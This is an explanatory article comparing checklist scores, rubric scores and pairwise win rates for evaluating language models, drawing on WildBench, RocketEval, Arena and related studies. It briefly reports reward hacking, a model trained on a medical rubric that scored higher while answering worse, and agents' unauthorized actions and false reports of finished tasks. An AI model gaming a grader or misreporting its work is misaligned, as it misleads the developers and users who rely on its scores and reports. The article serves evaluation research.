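A win rate records each comparison between two responses only as a win, a loss or a tie. It doesn't show which requirement the losing response missed, how much worse it was, or whether the winning response was any good. Lin and colleagues gave WildBench its checklists partly because a choice between two responses provides little information about either one.

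### Two models with the same average

Suppose every request has four checklist items. Model A always meets the first three and always fails the fourth. Model B meets each item with probability 0.75, independently of the others. Both models meet 75% of the items on average.

Suppose also that the response meeting more items wins. A always meets three, so the result depends only on B:

| Items B meets | Probability | Result |
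|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.6% | B wins by one item |
| 3 | 42.2% | Tie |
| 2 | 21.1% | A wins by one item |
| 1 | 4.7% | A wins by two items |
| 0 | 0.4% | A wins by three items |

B's strict pass rate is 31.6% and A's is 0%, but the win rate makes the two models look nearly equal. With ties counted as half, B's win rate is 31.6% + 21.1%, or about 53%. If the fourth item requires JSON because the user's software can't read anything else, the software can read 75% of B's responses and none of A's.

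A small test would reveal the difference in strict pass rates. B has a 98% chance of meeting every checklist item on at least one of ten requests. With the win rate, an evaluator would need about 740 requests for a 95% confidence interval around 52.7% to exclude 50%. Many published tests are too small for the differences they report. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) covers 53 win-rate comparisons from published papers. The median improvement was 7 percentage points, and 70% of the improvements were smaller than the test could reliably detect.

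Developers can also use the pass rate for each item to see what to fix. A has a single fault, and correcting it would give A a perfect score on this checklist. B fails each item a quarter of the time, so no single correction would help much. Qin and colleagues designed InFoBench for this kind of diagnosis.

B's win rate is above 50%, even though the averages are equal, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. B wins by only one item, but it can lose by three. With larger margins, the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model that wins 60% of comparisons by one item out of ten and loses the rest by five has the higher win rate, but its checklist score is 14 points lower than its opponent's.

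Evaluators can ask how much better one response is than another, as WildBench does, but the answer may not change the ranking. In *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on the model with the same name, people rated the response they preferred as "much better" or "slightly better". Taking the strength of these preferences into account left the models in the same order.

A win rate also doesn't reliably measure how different two models are. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' ratings predicted. They draw on choice theory to suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. A small but noticeable change could therefore decide many votes.

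### When both models improve or both fail

Suppose every checklist in the example had two more items, which both models always failed before an update and always met after it. The update would raise each model's checklist score from 50% to 83%, and B's strict pass rate from 0% to 31.6%. The win rate between them would stay at 52.7%, because both models would meet two more items on every request.

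Comparing each new model with a fixed older one avoids this problem, since the win rate then rises as models improve. But this works only until new models win nearly every comparison.

A win rate also does not distinguish two excellent responses from two useless ones. When Chen and colleagues calculated ratings from Arena votes, they counted each "both are bad" vote as half a win for both models, as they did for an ordinary tie. By these ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. People voted "both are bad" in 19.4% of comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Voters had become stricter, so the share of these votes does not show the models' progress. Fixed checklist items could have measured that progress, provided the judge applied them in the same way throughout.

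A draw is weak evidence that two models are equally capable. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of arena votes in which 30–40% of comparisons were draws. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest requests. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on the likelihood of a draw. Checklist results show whether both responses met every item or both met none.

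Some pairwise evaluations do record when both models fail. The voting platform described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* has separate options for "both good" and "both bad". *AUV-Bench* (2026), which tests models on making web pages, gives neither model credit if both pages fail to display. The comparison still counts in the total, so it lowers both models' win rates.

Another solution is to collect scores alongside the comparisons. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test on real requests to scientific agents, GPT-5.6 Sol won 64% of its decisive comparisons with Claude Opus 5. The share of scores below the acceptable line ranged from 39% for the most lenient of the three judges to 61% for the strictest. These shares cover every model tested, so they don't show how often the top two failed. But they do show that much of the work in this benchmark was poor, which the win rate could not show.

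### When neither response is clearly better

In the two-model example, the response that met more items won, which treats all items as equally important. If we assume nothing about their relative importance, one response is clearly better only if it is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. This gives a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of responses and leaves others unranked.

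*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to get to campus. One response names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in 12 words or fewer. Each response meets two of the four criteria and fails the two that the other meets. If the criteria met by the first response have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result.

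In general, let x_k be +1 if only the first response meets item *k*, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if their verdicts match. The checklist supports a win for the first response only if

Σ_k w_k x_k > 0

for every set of weights w that the evaluator considers reasonable. If any positive weights are allowed, this is the same as the rule above.

Applied to models A and B, the rule leaves many pairs unranked. B's response is clearly better on 31.6% of requests, A's is clearly better on 14.5%, and the two have identical verdicts on 10.5%. On the remaining 43.4%, B meets the fourth item but misses at least one that A meets. The winner of those comparisons depends on how much the fourth item matters:

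| Importance of item 4 | B wins | Tie | A wins | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as each other item | 31.6% | 42.2% | 26.2% | 52.7% |
| More than the other three together | 75.0% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 80.3% |
| Less than any other item | 31.6% | 10.5% | 57.8% | 36.9% |

The responses are the same in every row, but B's win rate ranges from 37% to 80%. A checklist score depends on the same choice of how much weight to give each item. If item 4 has 55% of the total weight, A scores 45%, and if it has 10%, A scores 90%. B averages 75% either way. An unweighted average isn't neutral either, because it gives every item equal weight. But the evaluator can see the weights and recalculate the score with different ones. Nobody can do that with a plain record of votes, because the voters haven't said what mattered to them.

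Model judges often make these trade-offs implicitly. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol pairs of short responses in which each was better on at least one criterion, with no instruction on how to weigh the criteria. It chose a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those its answer left out the trade-off it had made. When the prompt stated the partial-order rule, it chose no winners. Six smaller models sometimes broke the rule even when they were given the exact verdicts. Whenever one of them chose the same response in both display orders, that response met more criteria, so these models were in effect weighting the criteria equally.

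Conflicts may be less common among real responses than in the A and B example. Pan and colleagues also examined 30,425 human comparisons from the HUMAINE dataset, in which people judged responses on four broad qualities and overall. In 78% of comparisons, one response was at least as good on all four qualities and better on at least one. When people also picked an overall winner in these comparisons, they chose the other response less than 1% of the time. But someone who likes a response overall may rate it higher on everything, and a checklist of specific requirements could produce more conflicts.

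The ranking also depends on whose verdicts go into it. In a second dataset, MultiPref, several people rated the same pairs for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues applied the partial-order rule to 2,707 comparisons. The result contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of cases when they used that person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when they used the average of other people's ratings. So even when a winner can be picked without weighting the criteria, the user may prefer the other response.

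### Qualities that no item names

A checklist can also miss differences that are obvious in a direct comparison. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of compound interest in under 60 words, with a worked example and no formulas. One response is:

Compound interest is interest on the principal and on previously accumulated interest. For example, $100 at 10% becomes $110 after one year and $121 after two.

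Another is:

> Your bank pays you for leaving money there, and then it pays you for that payment too. If you put in $100 at 10%, you'll have $110 after a year. In the second year you earn $11 instead of $10, because last year's $10 is earning as well.

Both responses are accurate and meet every stated requirement, so both score 100% on the checklist. Most beginners would probably find the second clearer. A pairwise comparison can record that preference, but the checklist scores are tied.

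In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a large difference of this kind in legal work. For each of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses at three levels of quality, following instructions about traits such as depth of analysis, precision and willingness to take a position. Practicing lawyers then either compared the responses in pairs or scored them against criteria written by legal experts. Rankings from the pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rankings from the criteria.

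A correlation over three levels can change a lot when two levels swap places, so the individual judgments are a better guide to the size of the effect. The lawyers chose the response from the higher level in 66.9% of pairwise comparisons, while that response scored higher on the criteria 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one response took 4.7. When Yang and colleagues compared two levels on a single criterion, the scores were the same about three quarters of the time, so most of the criteria evidently didn't capture what separated the levels.

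Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may recognize qualities such as persuasive force without being able to list them in advance. Another possible explanation is that the criteria were a poor match for the differences built into the responses. The better responses were also usually longer. After collecting 300 more comparisons with the lengths reversed, the researchers estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better responses was associated with length. Some of that preference may be legitimate in legal work, because covering more exceptions takes more words.

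Even one person's checklist verdicts and preferences can differ. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts ranked model responses to executive decision tasks and also checked each response against a list of requirements written by the question's author. Kendall's tau between an expert's direct ranking and checklist ranking was 0.67. Without ties, that means the two rankings ordered about one in six pairs of responses differently. Different experts agreed somewhat more on the checklist rankings (0.43) than on the direct ones (0.34).

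The difference between checklist scores and win rates matters most among strong models, which may all meet nearly every requirement. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark on generating hypotheses, scored responses from 1 to 5 against a rubric. In its scientific domains, 95–98% of the scores were 4 or higher, while pairwise comparisons still separated the models. The paper recommends pairwise comparison for ranking and rubric scores for diagnosis. Its rubric used graded scores, but a checklist on which every model gets 100% would also fail to separate them.

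### Small items and serious errors

In the compound-interest example, each of the four requirements is worth 25%. An inaccurate explanation that meets the other three scores 75%. An accurate explanation that is 61 words long also scores 75%, although nearly any user would prefer it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated a weighted rubric score to test how easily a response can earn points. Mentioning a concrete item from the rubric without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as the score moved after a harmless paraphrase.

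They also trained a small model on this kind of score. Its medical rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but two model judges that weren't given the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. The pairwise comparisons showed a decline that the rubric score did not. On writing tasks, though, both judges strongly preferred the trained model.

A model judge can also give a high score to an answer that contains the right elements but is wrong as a whole. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a study of a Polish exam for a public-procurement appeals board. A model judge given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis awarded three model-written answers 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

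### Adding and weighting items

Checklist designers can reply that these are faults of particular checklists, and that they can add the missing questions. For the compound-interest request, they could ask, "Does the explanation make clear why the second year's interest is larger?" Only the second response would pass. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports evidence that this works. Refining rubrics with pairs of very good responses made the rubric scores better at predicting which of two strong responses another model would prefer, though that model's preferences may differ from people's.

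Each added item takes work to write and check, often by an expert. HealthBench needed 262 physicians, according to the survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues. An added item that requires a mention of the second year could also fail a good explanation that instead compares compound interest to a snowball. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists missing criteria and excessive constraints among common rubric defects.

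Adding more items can also make the total less informative. The survey describes a study that compared rubric scores with how often conversations led to business. Some dimensions predicted the outcome well and others hardly at all, and including the weak ones made the total less predictive.

A designer who can judge the main task's importance can give it more weight, but that may not be enough. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the rubric lowered the model's score on separate physician-written criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Reweighting the rubric made no real difference (25.3). Grouping the same items, so that a group counted only if the response met every item in it, raised the score to 34.9. Grouping prevents a minor item from making up for a serious error in the same group, but it also removes partial credit, and someone still has to decide which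 items belong together.

### Choosing a measure

An evaluator who collects both item verdicts and pairwise preferences can use each for the questions it answers best.

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which requirements does the model miss? | Pass rate for each item | Covers only listed requirements |
| How much of each request does the model fulfill on average? | Checklist score | Depends on the weights, which are equal by default |
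| How often does a response do everything the user asked? | Strict pass rate | One mistaken verdict can fail a good response |
| Has the model improved since its last version? | Checklist score on the same requests with the same judge, or win rate against the old version | Neither helps once results are near 100% |
| Are both responses unacceptable? | Pass rate on essential items, or separate "both good" and "both bad" votes | Voters' standards change over time |
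| Is one response better regardless of the weights? | Item-by-item comparison | Leaves some pairs unranked |
| Which response do people prefer, for whatever reason? | Win rate from human votes | Doesn't explain the preference |
| Which of two models is better when both meet nearly every requirement? | Pairwise comparison | Length and style can affect the result |

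## Whether checklist benchmarks rank models as people do

Developers often judge a benchmark by whether it puts models in the same order as human voters do. In 2024, Lin and colleagues checked this for WildBench, whose judge reads a checklist before it scores or compares responses. They compared WildBench's results with Chatbot Arena's ratings on hard English prompts, using the 14 models that also had Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval results.

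| Measure | Top 6 (Pearson) | All 14 (Pearson) | All 14 (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench comparisons | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| WildBench single scores | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| AlpacaEval, ordinary win rate | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Average response length | 0.472 | 0.554 | 0.376 |

Among the top six models, both WildBench measures match human rankings clearly better than the other benchmarks do. Across all 14 models, WildBench's comparisons still have a correlation with human rankings about 0.02 higher than AlpacaEval's, while the correlation for its single scores is slightly lower than AlpacaEval's.

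Lin and colleagues care most about the top six models because future models will compete with the best ones. But a correlation over six models can depend on a single model. Llama 3 8B had the sixth-highest Arena rating in the set, at 1144, one point above Qwen 1.5 72B. If those two swapped places, WildBench's best-known figure, the 0.98 correlation for its comparisons, would fall to 0.90 when recalculated from the published scores. The correlation would drop to 0.91 for WildBench's single scores, 0.86 for Arena-Hard and 0.72 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, so WildBench would still lead.

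Response length, in the last row of the table, is a useful baseline. It doesn't measure whether a response is correct, yet it correlates with the ratings at 0.55 because the better models in this set tended to write more. The set is also easy to rank because its ratings span a wide range, from 1251 for GPT-4 Turbo to 980 for Gemma 2B. With that gap, the stronger model should win about 83% of votes.

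A benchmark can match the human ranking of models well without grading any of their chat responses. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, tested how well 23 models could judge other models' responses. Ranking the models by this skill gave a Spearman correlation of 0.86 or 0.89 with Arena's human ranking, depending on which model supplied the correct verdicts. So a high correlation over a wide range of models is weak evidence that a benchmark grades responses well.

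### Removing the checklist

WildBench differs from rival benchmarks in more than its checklists. It uses hard requests from real users, like the Arena prompts behind the ratings, and Lin and colleagues give this as a reason for the close match. It also uses three baseline models, though that seems to matter little, since the correlation over 14 models was between 0.961 and 0.974 with any one of the three alone.

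To test the checklist's effect, Lin and colleagues removed it from the judge's prompt and recalculated the single scores. The Pearson correlation over all models fell from 0.925 to 0.905.

Fourteen models are too few to establish such a small difference. The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation *r* over *n* models is to convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For *r* = 0.925 and *n* = 14, z is 1.62 and the standard error is 0.30. The 95% interval for z is then 1.03 to 2.21, which converts back to a correlation between 0.77 and 0.98. Without the checklist, the interval is 0.72 to 0.97.

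Comparing those intervals slightly understates the evidence for the checklist, because both correlations come from the same models and share much of their error. Williams's test allows for this, but it also requires the correlation between the scores with and without the checklist, which Lin and colleagues don't give. If that correlation were 0.99, the p-value would be about 0.23. The correlation would have to exceed 0.996 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

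The paper also does not explain why its main table gives 0.940 for the single scores while the ablation gives 0.925 for what should be the same scores with the same checklists. The 0.015 gap is nearly as large as the supposed effect of the checklist. The ablation is compatible with a small benefit, no benefit, or slight harm.

### The 8B model that beat a 70B model

Lin and colleagues also describe a case in which WildBench and AlpacaEval disagreed about two models. One was Llama 3 70B. The other was a version of the much smaller Llama 3 8B that its developers had tuned with SimPO, a method of training on preferences between responses. AlpacaEval put the small model well ahead, and WildBench put it behind:

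| Measure | Tuned Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, ordinary win rate | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 44.7 | 34.4 |
| WildBench comparisons | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| WildBench single scores | 53.9 | 60.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 33.8 | 41.1 |

Correcting for length widens the small model's lead on AlpacaEval, so length doesn't explain it. Lin and colleagues attribute the lead to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its weaker judging prompt. WildBench results give some support to the explanation about tasks. The tuned 8B model was about as good as the 70B one at information-seeking and creative tasks, and the larger model's advantage came from other kinds of tasks. Information-seeking requests make up more than half of AlpacaEval.

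The second explanation has less support, at least if WildBench's prompt is stronger because of the checklist. Arena-Hard has no checklists and also ranks the 70B model ahead. Its tasks are mostly technical, which again suggests that the tasks explain the ranking.

The size of a model's lead also depends on the baseline opponent. In WildBench, the 70B model led by only 3.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100 when the baseline was GPT-4 Turbo, which AlpacaEval also uses, but by 13 points when it was Claude 3 Haiku.

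It isn't certain that WildBench was right, because the paper gives no Arena rating for the tuned model. The untuned 8B model was 69 points below the 70B model, but that doesn't show how much of the gap tuning closed with human voters.

Some developers trust WildBench more than AlpacaEval for models trained on preferences. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) says WildBench is less prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to please the judge without giving better answers, because its criteria are manually checked. The 8B case is consistent with that view, but a difference in tasks would explain it equally well.

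### Small judges with a strong model's checklist

There is better evidence that checklists help weak judges. In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace an expensive judge such as GPT-4o with a model small enough to run on one graphics card. They first looked at why small judges do badly. When they ran Qwen2 1.5B on WildBench's checklist questions three times, it gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions. Small judges were also easily influenced by their own earlier answers in the same conversation.

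RocketEval addresses both problems:

1. GPT-4o reads each request once and writes 5 to 10 yes/no questions about what a good response would contain.
2. The small judge answers each question separately, so that one answer can't influence the next.
3. The judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no" become a score between 0 and 1 for that item: P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]. An unsure judge gives about 0.5, so its guesses do less damage than they would as firm verdicts.
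4. The average over the items is the response's score.

An optional last step learns how much weight each item deserves from scores that people or a stronger model have already given.

Wei and colleagues ranked 12 models on WildBench's requests and compared the order with Arena's ratings on hard English prompts. The table below, calculated from their Kendall's tau figures, shows how many of the 66 pairs of models each method put in the opposite order from Arena. A random ranking would reverse about 33.

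| Judge | Analysis, then score | Score only | Six fixed questions | RocketEval checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 7 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20 | 24 | 13 | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30 | 28 | 42 | 42 |

When GPT-4o graded in the ordinary way, by writing an analysis and then giving a score, it reversed 3 pairs of models. Gemma 2 2B with a checklist reversed 4, and its Spearman correlation was 0.965, against 0.979 for GPT-4o. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter judge, reversed 2, and so "surpassed" GPT-4o by one pair.

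The checklist helps several weak judges a lot, but not all of them. Qwen2 7B did slightly worse with the checklist than with an ordinary analysis. Llama 3.2 3B did just as well giving a score with no analysis as it did with the checklist, so its problem may have been its own bad reasoning. The smallest Llama ranked the models worse than chance until the optional last step, which raised its Spearman correlation from −0.36 to 0.85.

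The fixed list covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail for every request, and was usually less useful than questions written for the specific request. One reason is that GPT-4o can put part of the solution into a question. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the user asks for the 15th day after Christmas in 2024, and the checklist includes a question about whether the response gives the answer "Jan 9 2025". A judge that can't work out the date can still check for it, but a mistake by GPT-4o would become part of the grading standard.

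RocketEval averages separate verdicts, so it supports checklist scores more directly than WildBench does. However, it provides little evidence about strong judges, because Wei and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o with the new method, and GPT-4o had almost no room to improve at ranking these 12 models. The main attraction for developers is the low cost. Running 1,000 evaluations with Gemma 2 2B costs about $28, including $2.87 to write all the checklists, compared with $3,400 for GPT-4o.

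### Lower correlations among stronger models

More recent studies have found much weaker agreement with human votes, even for benchmarks that did well in 2024. Arena-Hard's correlation with those votes depends heavily on which models are compared. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of 0.949 over 20 models, or 0.986 after adjusting the benchmark's scores for style. *Auto-Arena* (2024) found 0.857 over nine models.

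*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer version of Arena-Hard on 22 more recent models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau between the benchmark's ranking and Arena's averaged 0.48, which means about 60 of the 231 pairs of models were in the opposite order. In WildBench's 2024 comparison, tau for the original Arena-Hard was 0.89, with about 5 of 91 pairs in the opposite order.

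The choice of baseline was part of the problem. When every model was compared with o3, the strongest in the set, tau was only 0.32, because o3 beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts and those prompts didn't help rank the rest. The best baseline, Qwen3 32B, raised tau to 0.58, still far below the 2024 figure.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, ranked the 20 models with the most votes in a recent Arena dataset. Using the same settings for seven judges, they found Spearman correlations with the human ranking between 0.67 and 0.78. The highest had a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.92. They attribute the drop from older studies to the models, which were stronger and much more closely matched. When two models are nearly tied, their order in the human ranking also depends partly on chance, which no benchmark can predict.

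Liu and colleagues also found lower correlations than the benchmarks' designers originally reported. None of these three studies recalculated WildBench's correlation, so they don't show how far it would have fallen. The 0.98 correlation was measured on models from early 2024, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure among the leading models of 2026.

### Meeting constraints and winning votes

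IFEval's programs can't tell whether a response is helpful or pleasant to read, but the benchmark did very well in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Over 23 models, the Spearman correlations with Arena's style-controlled ranking of April 2025 were:

| Benchmark | Alone | Averaged with IFEval's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (loose) | 0.919 | – |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlpacaEval, ordinary win rate | 0.761 | 0.891 |
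| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |

The 23 models ranged from 10th to 119th on Arena, and stronger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so the correlation across all of them doesn't mean that people vote mainly on whether a response meets its constraints. Among the ten highest-ranked models, the scores in the paper give a correlation with Arena of only about 0.41 for IFEval and 0.34 for Arena-Hard. Estimates from ten models are rough, but both are much lower than the correlations for all 23. The average of the two benchmarks' rankings matches Arena's ranking better than either does alone, which suggests that they measure partly different strengths.

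The leading models of spring 2026 ranked very differently on popularity and on exact instruction following. In Arena's ranking for April 8, which the bank newsletter MUFG's *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026) reproduces, two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 held the first two places. Gemini 3.1 Pro was third, a version of Grok 4.20 fourth and GPT-5.4 sixth. On IFBench, which tests exact instruction following, Grok 4.20 led and the Claude models scored below 59%. Ai2 listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1% and GPT-5.4 at 73.9%.

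The two lists don't contain exactly the same model versions, so their rankings can't be properly correlated. Still, the model family that voters liked best was the weakest of the four at meeting unusual constraints. Gemini 3 Flash ranked tenth with voters but scored slightly higher on IFBench than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Training models to chat well doesn't guarantee that they follow instructions exactly either. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, models trained to chat made large gains on a version of WildBench, but none did well on IFEval. A checklist benchmark that accurately measured instruction following would therefore rank some models differently from Arena, and not every such difference would be an error.

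### What human votes measure

A benchmark's correlation with Arena also depends on which version of Arena's ranking researchers use. When Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis with the ranking that doesn't adjust for style, Arena-Hard's correlation rose from 0.905 to 0.936 and IFEval's fell from 0.919 to 0.893, which put Arena-Hard ahead. Whether a model judge (Arena-Hard) or a program (IFEval) ranks models more as people do therefore depends on whether formatting and length count as part of what people want.

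Some models may do better with human voters because of their writing style. Scores on *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions with known correct answers, had a correlation of 0.91 with Arena scores, but the Gemini 1.5 models did better with Arena's voters than on LiveBench. LiveBench's developers suspect that voters liked how those models wrote, though they didn't test this.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that ordinary annotators underestimated the number of factual errors in assertive responses, compared with more careful expert checks. The study used model-written responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. A checklist item about a specific fact directs the judge to that fact, which should help it catch errors if the item contains the correct answer or the judge can supply it.

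Votes also leave out failures that a user can't easily see. In October 2026, Arena added a separate Alignment Index, which uses records of agents at work to measure failures such as unauthorized actions and false reports that a task is finished.

People's expectations also affect their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT and Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, each person saw a page that described the model accurately, as a better one or as a worse one. People who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close.

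The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, and the description had no clear effect on it. Changes in people's ratings were related to whether the model had met expectations, with standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two rating scales, but not to the quality of the work.

Morabito and colleagues' experiment does not fully support their conclusion that public preference rankings measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves. Their participants thought they knew which model they were using, while Arena hides the names until after the vote. Participants also rated one model's usefulness and intelligence instead of choosing between two responses. The researchers acknowledge that hiding the names should reduce the effect of expectations, except when users can recognize a model from its writing.

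The measure of quality was also noisy. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about the same as the raters' scores did with one another. This noise makes any link between quality and ratings harder to find.

Individual votes are noisy too. When Lushtaku and colleagues rejudged 200 prompts from the arenas by hand, their agreement with the original voters was only 0.2 by Cohen's kappa. The seven model judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17 on English prompts. Thousands of votes can still produce a stable ranking because random disagreements largely cancel out, but the ranking will still reflect any preference that most voters share, such as a liking for confident prose.

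### Criticism of Arena's sampling

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena's rules favored a few large companies. Some developers could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. One tested 27 versions privately.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. If 27 identical variants each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. In November 2026, only 44 points separated first place from 28th. Fresh votes after release would reduce this error, but a developer could still use private testing to find out what Arena's voters like and release the variant that best matches it.

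The paper's other main criticism is that Google and OpenAI had received a large share of all Arena data, an estimated 19.2% and 20.4%, partly because Arena showed proprietary models more often and removed fewer of them. Showing a model more often doesn't by itself bias its rating, since the rating formula allows for unequal numbers of comparisons, but the data are useful for training. In the paper's experiments, adding even limited Arena data to the training mix improved results on Arena-Hard by up to 112% in relative terms.

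That result matters for the correlations because Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena. A developer with Arena data could improve on both, and the two rankings would then agree for a reason unrelated to general quality. WildBench is somewhat less exposed to this problem because it takes its requests from a different collection of conversations.

The critics had an interest in the outcome. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, they say they began asking questions in November 2024 after noticing that Arena showed their own open model, Aya Expanse, less often than proprietary ones. The next month, Arena published a policy committing to consistent sampling, but the researchers still saw differences.

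Arena has a commercial interest in defending the ranking. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena, then called LMArena, said it planned improvements but disputed several of the researchers' claims. It said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest labs often have several of the best models. This is a reasonable motive for the unequal sampling, but it doesn't address the concern that those labs also collect more training data.

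## Experiments with and without a checklist

Lin and colleagues removed the checklists from WildBench's prompt and measured the effect on only 14 models. A more sensitive test gives one judge the same responses with and without a checklist and compares every verdict with a human label, which yields hundreds of data points for each judge.

### Eight judges and six kinds of checklist

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2025) ran this test with GPT-4o and seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The judges chose the better response in 885 pairs from LLMBar, a dataset for testing whether a judge can tell which response follows the instruction. In many of the pairs, the worse response looks better at first glance. Annotators agree on the right choice more than 90% of the time. The judges also scored 250 InFoBench responses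 from 1 to 5, and the paper compared these scores with the rounded average of three experts' scores.

Without a checklist, the judge explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. With one, it marked each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and then gave an overall verdict. No formula combined the item verdicts, so the experiment tests the checklist as guidance for overall grading, not as a way to compute scores.

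Each judge evaluated every case ten times. For pairs, it judged the responses five times in each order, and the majority verdict counted, with a 5–5 split scored as half right. For single responses, the final score was the rounded average of the ten scores.

GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways:

- *Baseline*: precise yes/no questions that relate directly to the request, 4.6 per request on average for LLMBar.
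- *Specify*: the same, but GPT-4o also considers what a correct answer might contain.
- *Half length* and *one-and-a-half length*: the baseline prompt with a fixed number of items.
- *Self-refine*: GPT-4o criticizes the baseline checklist and rewrites it.
- *Ticking*: a prompt from an earlier paper that asks for two to eight items.

For a request to differentiate 2x² + 5x, the judge uses a baseline item to check whether the response applied the power rule correctly to 2x². A *Specify* item gives the judge the answer, because the judge checks whether the response arrived at 4x + 5. RocketEval's items sometimes give the answer too.

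### Using a checklist only where verdicts disagree

Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that judges need a checklist only for hard cases, and used the judge's inconsistency across ten runs to find them. If seven runs favor the first response and three favor the second, the inconsistency is 3. The judge repeats the evaluation with a checklist if that number reaches a threshold *k*, between 1 and 5. When the judge scores responses from 1 to 5 instead, inconsistency is the standard deviation of the ten scores.

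Using a checklist only on disputed pairs, where the judge's votes are split, can work better than using it on every pair or on none. As an invented example, suppose a judge's votes are unanimous on 70 of 100 pairs and right on 66 of those. A checklist would lower the 66 to 64 by drawing attention to minor points, but on the other 30 pairs it would raise the number of right choices from 17 to 21. The judge would get 83 pairs right with no checklist, 85 with a checklist on every pair, and 87 with a checklist only on the disputed pairs.

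In the pairwise task, selective use brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. Chance alone would produce two or three. But the 48 tests aren't independent, because the six tests for each judge share the same pairs and the same verdicts without a checklist. Four judges account for all 20 results:

| Judge | Significant results, out of 6 |
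|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Mistral Small 24B, Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 each |

So the evidence is closer to four judges out of eight than to 20 cases out of 48. Furuhashi and colleagues also don't specify the threshold when they describe the tests. If they chose the best of the five values for each judge on the same data, some of the improvement comes from that choice.

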